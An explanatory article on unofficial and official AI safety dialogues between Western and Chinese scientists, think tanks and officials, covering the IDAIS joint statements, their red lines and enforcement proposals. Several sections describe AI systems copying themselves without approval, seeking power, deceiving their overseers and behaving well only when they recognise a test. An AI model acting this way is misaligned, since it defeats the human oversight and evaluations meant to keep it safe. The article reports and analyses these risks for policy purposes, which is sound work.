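# Dialogue on AI safety between Western and Chinese researchers and officials

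## What these dialogues are and how they began

In September 2026, at the end of a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By then, scientists, policy scholars and company staff from China and Western countries had spent years discussing the dangers of advanced AI, mostly without government participation. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that connects Chinese and foreign experts, has counted twelve unofficial dialogues, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Their common subject is AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

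### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort such meetings into tracks. Track 1 means official talks between governments. In Track 1.5, serving officials take part informally alongside outside experts. Track 2 talks are among scientists, scholars, former officials and company staff, with no serving officials. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, a guide from the United States Institute of Peace, uses the same scheme.

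Only Track 1 can commit a state, but it is also the track most exposed to other disputes between the two governments. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, and the Chinese side did not connect the call. Official delegations can also lack technical depth. When the two governments first met on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's team included political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as a mismatch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the leaders' approval yields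 "a channel rather than a process" unless the talks are backed by agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds.

In Track 1.5 dialogues, officials can set aside their talking points, try out ideas without being held to them, hear how the other side reacts to a proposal, and keep meeting when formal talks have collapsed. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, gives the example of a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019. It brought together active and retired officials and military officers, along with think-tank experts. The discussions were non-binding, and officials often described them as "frank and candid".

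Track 2 dialogues have the least authority but usually the most time. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), former US official R. David Edelman defends them by arguing that experts can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability", and that people in office have no time for long dialogues and fifty-page studies. That deniability also means governments may ignore the results. USIP's practitioners therefore emphasize "transfer", which requires participants to carry ideas back to officials or the public through briefings, memos or articles.

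Candour is not always comfortable. A senior official told DefenseScoop (2024) about an exchange on acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official asked for a "75% safety level". The Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was really acceptable, and he replied by asking what that would cost, one dead American? He may have been joking. (With an official at the table, the meeting was Track 1.5 on a strict reading, though the article calls these dialogues Track 2. People use the labels loosely.)

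*Topics for Track IIs*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that participants who speak frankly about technical matters might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal what their own side's systems can do. People who work in Track 2 may also expect too much of governments. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six participants in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for the two governments. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the participants in unofficial talks rated the chances of progress higher on nearly every topic. The sample was small and most of the thirteen people were Kimmel's own contacts, but the gap is still a reason for caution when a Track 2 statement describes something as within reach.

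### The dangers under discussion

Most of the talks concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Misuse is harm that a person does with such a model, for instance by using it to help make a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A model that obeys a terrorist is dangerous even though it is under control. Alignment is the work of getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Some joint statements set red lines, which are capabilities or behaviours that the signatories say no AI system may have or show, such as copying itself without human approval.

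### One Chinese word for safety and security

The everyday Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers distinguish. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows a definition of safety as concerning the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security as concerning the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to stress national security and crime, but the two names are usually translated identically into Chinese. The engineers' slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" becomes a tautology when translated literally. Zhao, who teaches at Wuhan University, wants Chinese engineers to use *anbao* (安保) for security from now on, without changing the names of existing laws.

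The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safe" or "secure", which causes trouble for diplomacy. For years, senior Communist Party leaders used the phrase "ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable." They could have meant that engineers should build systems that do not hurt people and that people can stop, or that China should protect its AI from enemies and keep it under national control. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, judged from the context that they meant "secure".

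Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choices vary. The Chinese drafters of a standard for generative AI gave it the English title "Basic security requirements", while CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly used "safety" in its translation. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), an English version of a Chinese think tank's white paper, uses "security" where an English reader would expect "safety", in a passage about public worry over intelligent machines, from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

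Observers disagree about how much the ambiguity hides. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objected that ten of the seventeen had also contributed to official standards in which *anquan* is primarily political. Those standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The overlap shows that these companies routinely work with the political meaning, but not what they had in mind when they signed a pledge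 about testing models.

Sheehan interprets *anquan* by looking at the words around it. He told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that the Party had mostly meant ideology, political stability and content when it spoke of *anquan* in AI, but that newer documents mention the term alongside large industrial accidents, which is closer to Western usage. His approach seems the right way to read any official text that uses the word, and it means that a joint statement on "AI safety" is weak evidence of agreement until one has checked the context. The American and Chinese teams in talks between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing also found that they needed a shared glossary before they could be sure of each other's meaning, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

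### Who takes part

Four Chinese state bodies come up repeatedly. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and online content, and developers must file their models with it before a public launch. The Ministry of Science and Technology makes research policy. According to Sheehan, before ChatGPT it was the only part of the government that wrote about loss of human control. The Foreign Ministry handles diplomacy and issues China's account of the summits. TC260, whose full name CSET gives as "National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity", writes technical standards, including the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration had supporting roles in the official talks with Washington, alongside the agencies for economic planning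 and for industry.

The Chinese experts come from a small circle of institutions. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the policy scholar Xue Lan are both at Tsinghua University. So is the Center for International Security and Strategy, whose deputy director, Xiao, wrote *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The Beijing Academy of AI, a state-sponsored laboratory, develops large models and holds a yearly conference that foreign researchers attend. Shanghai AI Lab, also state-affiliated, was launched at the city's World AI Conference in 2020 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #5*) and has become one of China's most prolific producers of safety research. Concordia AI describes itself as a social enterprise with no government money or affiliation. It advises on safety, publishes in English on Chinese developments and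 hosts meetings.

On the Western side, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation to the 2024 talks. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. Brookings runs a long-standing dialogue with Tsinghua on AI and national security, and the Carnegie Endowment studies Chinese AI policy. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI in 2024, convenes senior scientists from both sides, as *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the leading Western developers, send staff to some of the meetings.

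Sheehan observes that technology executives often dominate the American debate on AI policy, while in China academics fill the government's advisory bodies and help develop policy. A Western scientist who persuades a colleague at Tsinghua may therefore get closer to a government than one who persuades a colleague in California.

### Exchanges before October 2023

Western and Chinese researchers were working together on AI safety long before anyone called it dialogue. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although most of the Americans' papers had no foreign co-author. Chinese laboratories began to issue ethics principles in 2018. According to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, these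 were fairly general and did not specifically address the most advanced models. The Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of AI published in May 2019 with Tsinghua, Peking University and other institutions, went a little further. Alongside broader advice on ethics, they called for continued research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most intellectual work) and superintelligence, and warned against a malicious race to build AI.

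The think-tank exchanges also date from around 2019, when Brookings and Tsinghua began talks limited to military and national-security uses of AI. Both teams worked discreetly, partly to give their governments the confidence to deal with each other directly. China-US Focus reports that experts in exchanges of this kind have clarified terms, gone through case studies and simulated conflicts. Outsiders could not learn from these talks whether Chinese scientists feared that AI itself might escape control. A few signs of that fear appeared in 2021, in a paper by the computer scientist Gao Wen and in ethical norms from an expert committee of the science ministry, but Sheehan describes the concern as marginal in China until ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

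The pace changed in spring 2023. Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of AI told Knight (2023) that several Chinese scientists, including the academy's director, had signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause in building more powerful systems. Zhang did not sound alarmed himself. He said the academy had long concentrated on more immediate risks, and that smarter models might even make things safer. In May, Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, spoke of the need to avoid losing control of advanced AI. Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China #1* that it knew of no earlier public mention of the idea by the chief executive of a major Chinese technology company.

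The Beijing Academy of AI held its conference on 9 and 10 June 2023. More than 200 scholars and practitioners took part, some of them online, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. On the opening morning, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, described ChatGPT as the start of a "new industrial revolution". CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* notes that he later led China's delegation to the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The second day included an all-day forum on "AI Safety and Alignment", which Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated. Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) advertised live streams on Weibo and WeChat.

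Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened the forum by video. He asked for international norms that all countries would help to write and for verifiable ways to build trust that powerful systems were being developed safely. He suggested that scientists start by sharing safety research. He also said China had "some of the best AI talent in the world", a line the state-run Global Times (2023) put near the top of its report. Yao and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, discussed how countries might cooperate before an arms race began. Russell's most pressing worry seemed to be unrestrained competition among technology companies, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). Huang Tiejun, the academy's dean, argued that people knew too little about building safe AI to consider the discussion closed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer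 of neural networks who had just left Google to speak about the risks, gave the closing talk. He said that superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he used to think, and that he knew of no case in which a far less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one.

Not everyone at the conference agreed, and the disagreement was not along national lines. Huang's views were closer to Hinton's than Yann LeCun's were. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said the field was nowhere near human-level intelligence and that well-chosen objectives would keep future systems controllable, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023).

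The forum was a day of speeches, and no government or company took on any obligations there. The forum mattered because some of China's most respected computer scientists discussed extreme risks in public with Western colleagues, at a conference that a vice minister had helped to open. This made the topic easier for other Chinese researchers to take up. The forum also brought together people who would keep meeting, including Yao, Hinton and Huang, who all attended the scientists' dialogue in Beijing in March 2024, which the academy also helped host.

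In July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who advises his government, told the council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned of misuse by terrorists and said that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In the same speech he accused a "certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing the progress of others.

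## The scientists' meetings and their joint statements

In October 2023, three months after the Security Council debate, more than twenty scientists and governance experts met for three days at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, to try to agree on what governments and companies should do about the dangers of advanced AI. Andrew Yao and the Université de Montréal's Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, convened the meeting with Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. Russell had shared the stage with Yao in Beijing that June. Zhang, a former president of Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four more have followed, and the participants have issued a joint statement after each.

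### How a dialogue runs

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series. The forum began inside FAR.AI in 2023 and later became independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to FAR.AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The meetings' dates and hosts come from that page and from Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

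| Meeting | Date and place | Hosts and partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023, Ditchley Park | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Ditchley Foundation | Preventing the worst outcomes |
| Beijing | March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines |
| Venice | September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines |
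| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Lab | Deception by AI systems |
| London | April 2026, Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Attacks by people using AI |

The four founders convened the first group themselves. Later signatories include computer scientists, governance scholars, former officials, a few company staff and employees of the Safe AI Forum. Heide had already considered the format in *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which advised organisers to find non-partisan funding and to treat such an event as a joint search for the truth, not a negotiation. Participants therefore sign as individuals. Some decline, and Tsinghua AIR noted at the time that only part of the Oxford group had signed.

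Officials join the meetings only after the scientists have finished their statement. In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day discussing research and regulation and completing the text, then presented it on the second day to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The Venice and Shanghai meetings followed the same order. Officials therefore have no chance to weaken the text, but they also have no obligation to act on it. Each meeting is in effect a Track 2 dialogue with a Track 1.5 session at the end, though the separation is not strict, since a senior manager at Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the Venice statement.

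The scientists appear to draft in English. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the London statement in both languages and labels the English as the original. The versions sometimes differ. In English, the London signatories wrote that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" were at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which is probably a slip. Under the English version of the Oxford text, developers should satisfy regulators that a system will stay within the red lines. The Chinese version adds that they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which is closer to a licensing requirement.

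### Oxford: registration and an off switch

The Oxford statement came out on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened. Nineteen people signed it, four of them from institutions in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of AI. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text. The signatories worried about convincing misinformation, terrorists using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, systems escaping human control, and well-behaved systems that might still weaken existing institutions. They believed these dangers together might pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

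The scientists were more specific about remedies than about the risk. They said governments should require registration of every model above some level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. Governments should also monitor large data centres, track incidents and make developers submit to independent audits. The scientists also called for red lines, and said any system that crossed one should be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. Russell added that developers who could not show that their systems were safe should not build or deploy them.

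The signatories did not say where the red lines lay. They also did not discuss how their shutdown rule would work once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Some developers, including several leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run a copy, and no government can find and delete every copy. The London signatories acknowledged this in 2026 when they called such releases irreversible.

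The Oxford group also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in the same proportion. The same figure appears in a paper that Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and others circulated that month. *Science* published it in May 2024 as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". The paper estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of publications on AI concerned safety, and argued that companies were putting vast sums into capability while safety research fell behind. It proposed that governments adopt rules that would tighten automatically when models reached set levels of capability and relax if progress slowed. Such rules could appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance, since they would restrict developers little if progress were slow,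 but they require someone to measure capability well.

### The Beijing red lines

Five months after Oxford, the second meeting supplied the missing list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries, which the signatories called non-exhaustive:

- Without "explicit human approval and assistance", no system should be able to make a copy of itself or improve itself. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well as making an exact copy.
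- No system should act to increase its power and influence "unduly".
- No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross any of the other four lines.

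A World Economic Forum article (2025) that cites the Beijing statement distinguishes harmful uses of AI by people from harmful behaviour by the systems themselves. The Beijing list covers both. The weapons line mainly concerns what a person can do with a model's help, and most of the rest concerns what a model might do unprompted. Some of the wording is vague. "Unduly" and "substantially" can be read in many ways, and the scientists put no figure on serious financial loss. The other four lines depend on the one on deception, because a regulator who cannot trust a model's behaviour under test cannot tell whether it has crossed them.

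To enforce the lines, the scientists proposed that governments register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets for AI. Developers would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross a line.

The twenty-four signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. No employee of a leading Western developer signed. Hinton signed but may have joined remotely, since Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes his visit to Shanghai in July 2025 as apparently his first to China. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the chief executives who heard the proposal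 on the second day included Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, and officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers wrote that account, and the enthusiasm could have been politeness to distinguished visitors.

### Could anyone check the line on self-copying?

Some violations of the first red line would be obvious. For example, a model working on an unrelated task might copy its own weights to a rented server and start running there without any person's approval or help. If an engineer tells a model to launch ten more instances of itself, the engineer has clearly approved, so the model does not cross the line.

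The wording makes intermediate cases harder to judge. The scientists wrote that no system should be *able* to copy or improve itself, so a model may cross the line by having the ability, even if it never uses it. They also asked for both approval and assistance. Taken literally, this means a company would be in breach if its staff approved a fully automatic training run for a new model but did not assist with it. The drafters may not have intended this, but an inspector would need to know whether they did.

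Since the line is about ability, evaluators can check it by experiment. They can put a model in a sealed network, give it the tools and passwords it would have in ordinary use, tell it to copy itself and see how far it gets. Shanghai AI Lab has done work of this sort. In July 2025 it published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that includes red lines and earlier warning levels for self-replication. An accompanying technical report covered 18 leading models. An experiment can show that a model is able to copy itself, but it is much harder to show that a model is unable to, because the testers may have given it poor tools or the model may have held back.

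Checking events inside a company is a separate problem. A regulator with access to power and chip records has a fair chance of noticing a big training run, because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But copying a finished model can take minutes and a few machines, and is most likely to show up in the developer's own logs and network controls. A foreign government would therefore need an inspector on site or would have to take the developer's word.

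AI-assisted development has made the Beijing statement's clause about building new systems "of similar or greater abilities" harder to apply. By 2026 models write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research for their successors. People still set the goals and sign off on the results, so the companies can say that they have approved and assisted throughout. But a researcher can approve each change after reading it, a thousand changes unread, or a month of work in one sentence. At some point in that range approval no longer gives people real control, and the statement's wording does not establish where.

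Shanghai AI Lab's framework treats self-replication separately from "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D". The word "uncontrolled" leaves room for automated research under supervision. For an inspector to be able to apply the Beijing line, it would probably have to go further and name the decisions that people must make themselves, such as starting a large training run or giving a system access to its own weights, and require a signed record of each one.

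### Venice: how to enforce a red line

At their third meeting, in September 2024, the scientists discussed enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals, which depend on one another.

The first proposal, on emergency preparedness, would have each country give an authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The authorities would agree on a minimum set of measures: registering models, disclosing information about them, reporting incidents, preparing contingency plans and setting tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger an agreed response. The scientists wanted this done regardless of when people expect very advanced AI to arrive.

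Under the second proposal, the safety assurance framework, regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a Beijing red line. A developer would need to do only limited testing on a model below these thresholds, but for a model above them it would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the design is safe, like those engineers prepare in other safety-critical industries. Independent auditors would check it with access to the company's staff, systems and records, and a government could forbid further training until outside experts had approved it. Monitoring would continue after release, and a system operating outside the conditions assumed in its safety case would shut down automatically.

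The third proposal was for research on verification, meaning ways for a government to check what a developer or another government claims about its systems. The scientists mentioned independent audits, tamper-resistant software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. They also wanted methods that protect confidential information, since neither companies nor states will show a rival everything.

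Verification matters most, because a government that has to take its competitor's safety cases on trust has little reason to delay its own models. The signatories pointed out that trusted verification had made international agreements possible before, despite political tension. That precedent is encouraging, but a model is a file, which is harder for inspectors to track than missiles and warheads they can count. The signatories also admitted that the science needed to control very advanced systems does not yet exist, so nobody knows what a convincing safety case for one would contain.

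Two versions of the text differ in places where the wording was delicate. In the IDAIS version, a safety case is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, and the research funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels printed a version in which the developer must transparently show a low probability of harm, and the funds should reach a third of AI research and development. Futurism, a technology news site, found the statement vague about the risks. This is a fair criticism of the opening paragraphs, which mention only loss of control and malicious use, though the Beijing list had already given much of the detail.

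About thirty people signed the statement in Venice, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the first signatory from a leading Western developer.

### Shanghai and London: present dangers

The Shanghai meeting, held in July 2025 just before the city's World AI Conference, dealt almost entirely with the last of the Beijing red lines. The signatories wrote that some current systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and supported this with examples and case studies. Concordia AI, whose chief executive Brian Tse signed the statement, observed that much of the content repeated earlier texts. It saw the claim about current systems as the main change, because the scientists had previously placed most of the risk in the future.

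Much of the research on deceptive behaviour at the time came from experiments designed to provoke it. Such experiments can show that a model can deceive its overseers and will do so under some conditions, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Even so, the finding weakens the Venice plan, in which a model's test results determine how much scrutiny it gets. If a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, it may never trigger the early-warning thresholds.

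The Shanghai signatories responded with three demands. Developers should carry out rigorous safety evaluations, including attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and keep monitoring models after release. Countries should agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Researchers should also work on systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards to a finished model. The last demand addresses deception most directly, because it relies least on detecting it, but it is also the furthest from current practice.

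At the London meeting in April 2026, the subject shifted from the behavior of AI systems to their misuse by people. All four founders signed the statement, which predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". The signatories wrote that leading models could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and could finish in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks. They considered some damage likely because preparation had lagged. They expected similar risks in biology to follow more slowly, but stated that in two years leading models had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

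The group recommended that governments and developers set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing and, if necessary, delayed release, and that they write these thresholds into a legal compact. It said people who defend hospitals, power grids and similar systems should get early access to new models so that they can repair flaws first, and companies should verify the identity of users of the most capable cyber models. In biology, the group asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. For models with published weights, it suggested removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data, since few other safeguards still work once the weights are public. It said this would slow the spread of such knowledge but was not a lasting solution.

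The forecast runs until April 2027 and will be hard to score because the scientists did not define "certain", "minimal" or "state-level". Evidence from the following months is mixed. *Five Eyes on AIs*, an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya about a June 2026 warning from the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries, predicts that the most advanced AI-enabled operations will stay with capable states and that most other groups will use commercial or open-source tools to improve what they already do. However, the firm's *Monthly cyber threat reports issue 19* discusses a ransomware intrusion that an AI agent conducted from start to finish. Both can be true, since an unskilled criminal may become able to do some things that once needed a state's resources while the best state teams remain well ahead.

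The timescales in the five statements roughly show how the mood changed. In Oxford the scientists placed existential risk "in the coming decades", and in Beijing "within our lifetimes". In Venice they thought catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time". In Shanghai they described the behaviour of existing systems, and in London they gave a one-year forecast. The threats they described also became more specific, from danger to humanity in general to attacks on water supplies and air traffic control. The request for a third of research budgets, prominent in the Oxford and Beijing statements, is missing from the London one.

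The scientists were still worried about loss of control. In London they named it as one of the risks ahead, and they presented the trouble in cybersecurity as a warning of what happens when preparation comes late. Starting with criminals and terrorists also has a political advantage, because Washington and Beijing can act against them without accepting that their own laboratories are the danger. The London group said that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, though the scientists had not singled out any country in Oxford, Beijing or Venice.

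### Open letters

Some of the same people have signed shorter appeals alongside hundreds of others. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin all signed it.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported from the opening of the UN General Assembly. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Tang Jie, as founder of Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name), and Brian Tse. Zeng Yi, by then also dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing, contributed a supporting remark to the call. By early December 2026,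 governments had not reached such an agreement.

One reason may be that the list grows as more people help to write it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), the report of a meeting in Athens, groups the participants' proposals into seven areas. These include loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, which the Beijing scientists had covered, but also children's safety, lethal autonomous weapons and human rights. The specific lines had notable support but not full consensus. Any government can find something to object to on a list that long, and negotiating a treaty on human rights and AI would be different from negotiating one on self-copying software.

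In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised a simpler and more radical statement. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The IDAIS scientists have generally proposed instead that a developer may proceed if it can prove that its system will not cross the red lines. In practice the difference may be small for the most powerful systems, since nobody can yet prove this.

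### The same few names?

The statements clearly have a core group of repeat signatories, and a sceptic could argue that they show only agreement within a small circle of friends. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 58 different signatories for the first four meetings, about half of whom signed only once. Of the 32 who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed before. Bengio, Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield have signed every time, as have Heide and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI. Several of the other repeat signatories work for the Safe AI Forum, and counting the organisers' own staff makes the core group look somewhat larger than it is.

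Newcomers have had varied backgrounds, however. The eleven newcomers in Shanghai included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that helps write standards and evaluates models for safety. An outsider can learn more from their presence than from another signature by Yao, because they had less of a public record on extreme risks and work closer to the people who write the rules.

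Gardels compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 with about thirty scientists from both sides of the Cold War and which he credits with influencing several arms-control treaties. He co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral judge, but his comparison answers part of the objection. A group that keeps meeting can work on a problem in stages, as this one did when it drew red lines in Beijing, designed their enforcement in Venice and then addressed the possibility that models would cheat on the tests. The group may also influence its members' own governments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes grew out of a group of "policy entrepreneurs" who had long warned of catastrophe, and Zhang Ya-Qin claimed in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic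 Risks* that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the statements.

Repeated signatures do not show how common these views are among AI researchers in either country. The organisers invite people who are willing to discuss extreme risks, and someone who thinks the subject is overblown, as Yann LeCun did in Beijing in 2023, has little reason to come. A more important limitation is that nobody signed any of the first four statements as an employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba. These companies would have to register their models, submit safety cases and delay releases if governments adopted the proposals.

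## Talks among policy experts, companies and research groups

OpenAI and Anthropic began private talks with Chinese experts before the scientists met at Ditchley Park. In July and October 2023, people from the two companies and from Cohere, a Canadian developer, met in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The Financial Times first reported the meetings in January 2024.

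### The company channel

According to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, the Shaikh Group, which usually mediates conflicts in regions such as the Middle East, led the talks. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that governments knew about the talks, and that participants discussed the risks of AI and wanted to encourage investment in safety research. Cohen (2024) reports in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* that they also discussed misinformation and threats to social cohesion.

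The Western delegation consisted of developers, but ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and Google DeepMind received a briefing without attending, according to DailyAI. The Western companies could learn how Chinese academics saw the risks, but no one in the Chinese delegation could change how a Chinese company tested its models.

Chinese companies joined a later effort in September 2024, when Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu announced that they were developing security standards for large language models with Microsoft, Google and Meta through the World Digital Technology Academy in Geneva (GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*). The following January, Singer (2025) described an upcoming summit as a chance for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety measures, in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. The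 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that industry consortia either admit Chinese companies or set up a separate track with them. There is little public record of direct talks about extreme risks between leading Western and Chinese developers since the Geneva talks.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security is much better documented. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at a conference in July 2019, after which people from Brookings proposed regular talks to the centre's chair, Fu Ying, according to Xiao Qian in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The first round took place that October. Fu led the first three rounds with John Allen, a retired American general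 who was then president of Brookings, according to the South China Morning Post. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence, later took over the American team. The two sides had held fourteen rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the dialogue.

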